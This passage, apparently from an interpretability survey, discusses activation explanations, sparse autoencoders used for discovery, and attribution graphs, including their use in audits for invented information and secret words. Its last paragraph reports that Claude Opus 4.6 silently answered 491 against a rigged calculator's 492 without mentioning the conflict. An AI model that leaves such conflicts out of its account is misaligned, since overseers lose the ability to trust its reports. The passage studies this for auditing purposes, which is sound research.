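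Newer training methods reduce false claims in the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones, which made such claims substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the reconstructor model the range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting a single one, and report that this curbs the growth of false claims. Neither method directly checks claims about the model's own reasoning, which usually can't be compared with any text.

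NLAs also take a lot of compute. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 12,400-token chain of thought would take about 6.2 million. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a passage and describing the average. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model was inventing information, because signs of this were present throughout the passage, but harder to find a secret word that appeared in the descriptions mostly at the start of the answer.

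### SAEs as tools of discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the poor results of SAEs come mostly from detection and steering tasks, where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Probes and prompts usually work better for these tasks. SAEs do better when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, as in "Which concepts predict whether people click on a headline?", because a dictionary can list candidates and a probe cannot.

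To use an SAE in this way, a researcher finds latents that predict the outcome and has a language model describe them. Latents from headlines include one for protests and one for questions about how to do something. The researcher can then treat each description as a hypothesis and test it with other methods, such as having a language model label new headlines for the concept. The latent does not have to be a good detector, because a protest latent that misses some kinds of protest can still suggest the right hypothesis.

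Other failures matter more for discovery. If a latent merges two concepts, the researcher may credit the wrong one, and a concept missing from the dictionary will not appear on the list. SAEs did not reliably help in the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was also a discovery task. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents in earlier work succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model. Discovery may therefore depend on whether the concept appears often enough in the SAE's training text.

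### Explaining a two-step answer

For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an attribution graph built from dictionary latents reveals a "Texas" step, and swapping "Texas" for "California" confirms that the model can use this step. Peng, Movva and colleagues count this kind of work as discovery, because nobody has to specify "Texas" in advance. However, a researcher would have guessed this step and could have trained a probe for it. Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when few people would guess the step, as with the latents for pairs of final digits in addition.

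A researcher could look for neurons that fire at "Dallas" and add "Texas", then switch them off and see whether the model still answers "Austin". This test uses no transcoder, so the researcher need not worry that one has invented a shortcut. But if the fact is spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest, the researcher has to assemble the "Texas" step from a group of them, and switching off only a few may not change the answer.

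An NLA might mention only Texas. Šekrst and Geld point out that "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" could get the same reconstruction score, although only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas. Editing "Texas" to "California" in the description and steering with the difference would test whether Texas affects the model's output. It would not show which earlier step produced Texas, because an NLA describes one internal state and not how internal states combine across layers.

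Bazzani and Mossing tested something similar with competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out any steps. A language model judged whether the description at the last token before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The test also accepts any technique that suits the problem, so a verbaliser could pass by guessing a standard method that Qwen3-8B did not use.

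Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the methods to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's output. The researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and at the final answer the model attended more strongly to its own result than to the calculator's.
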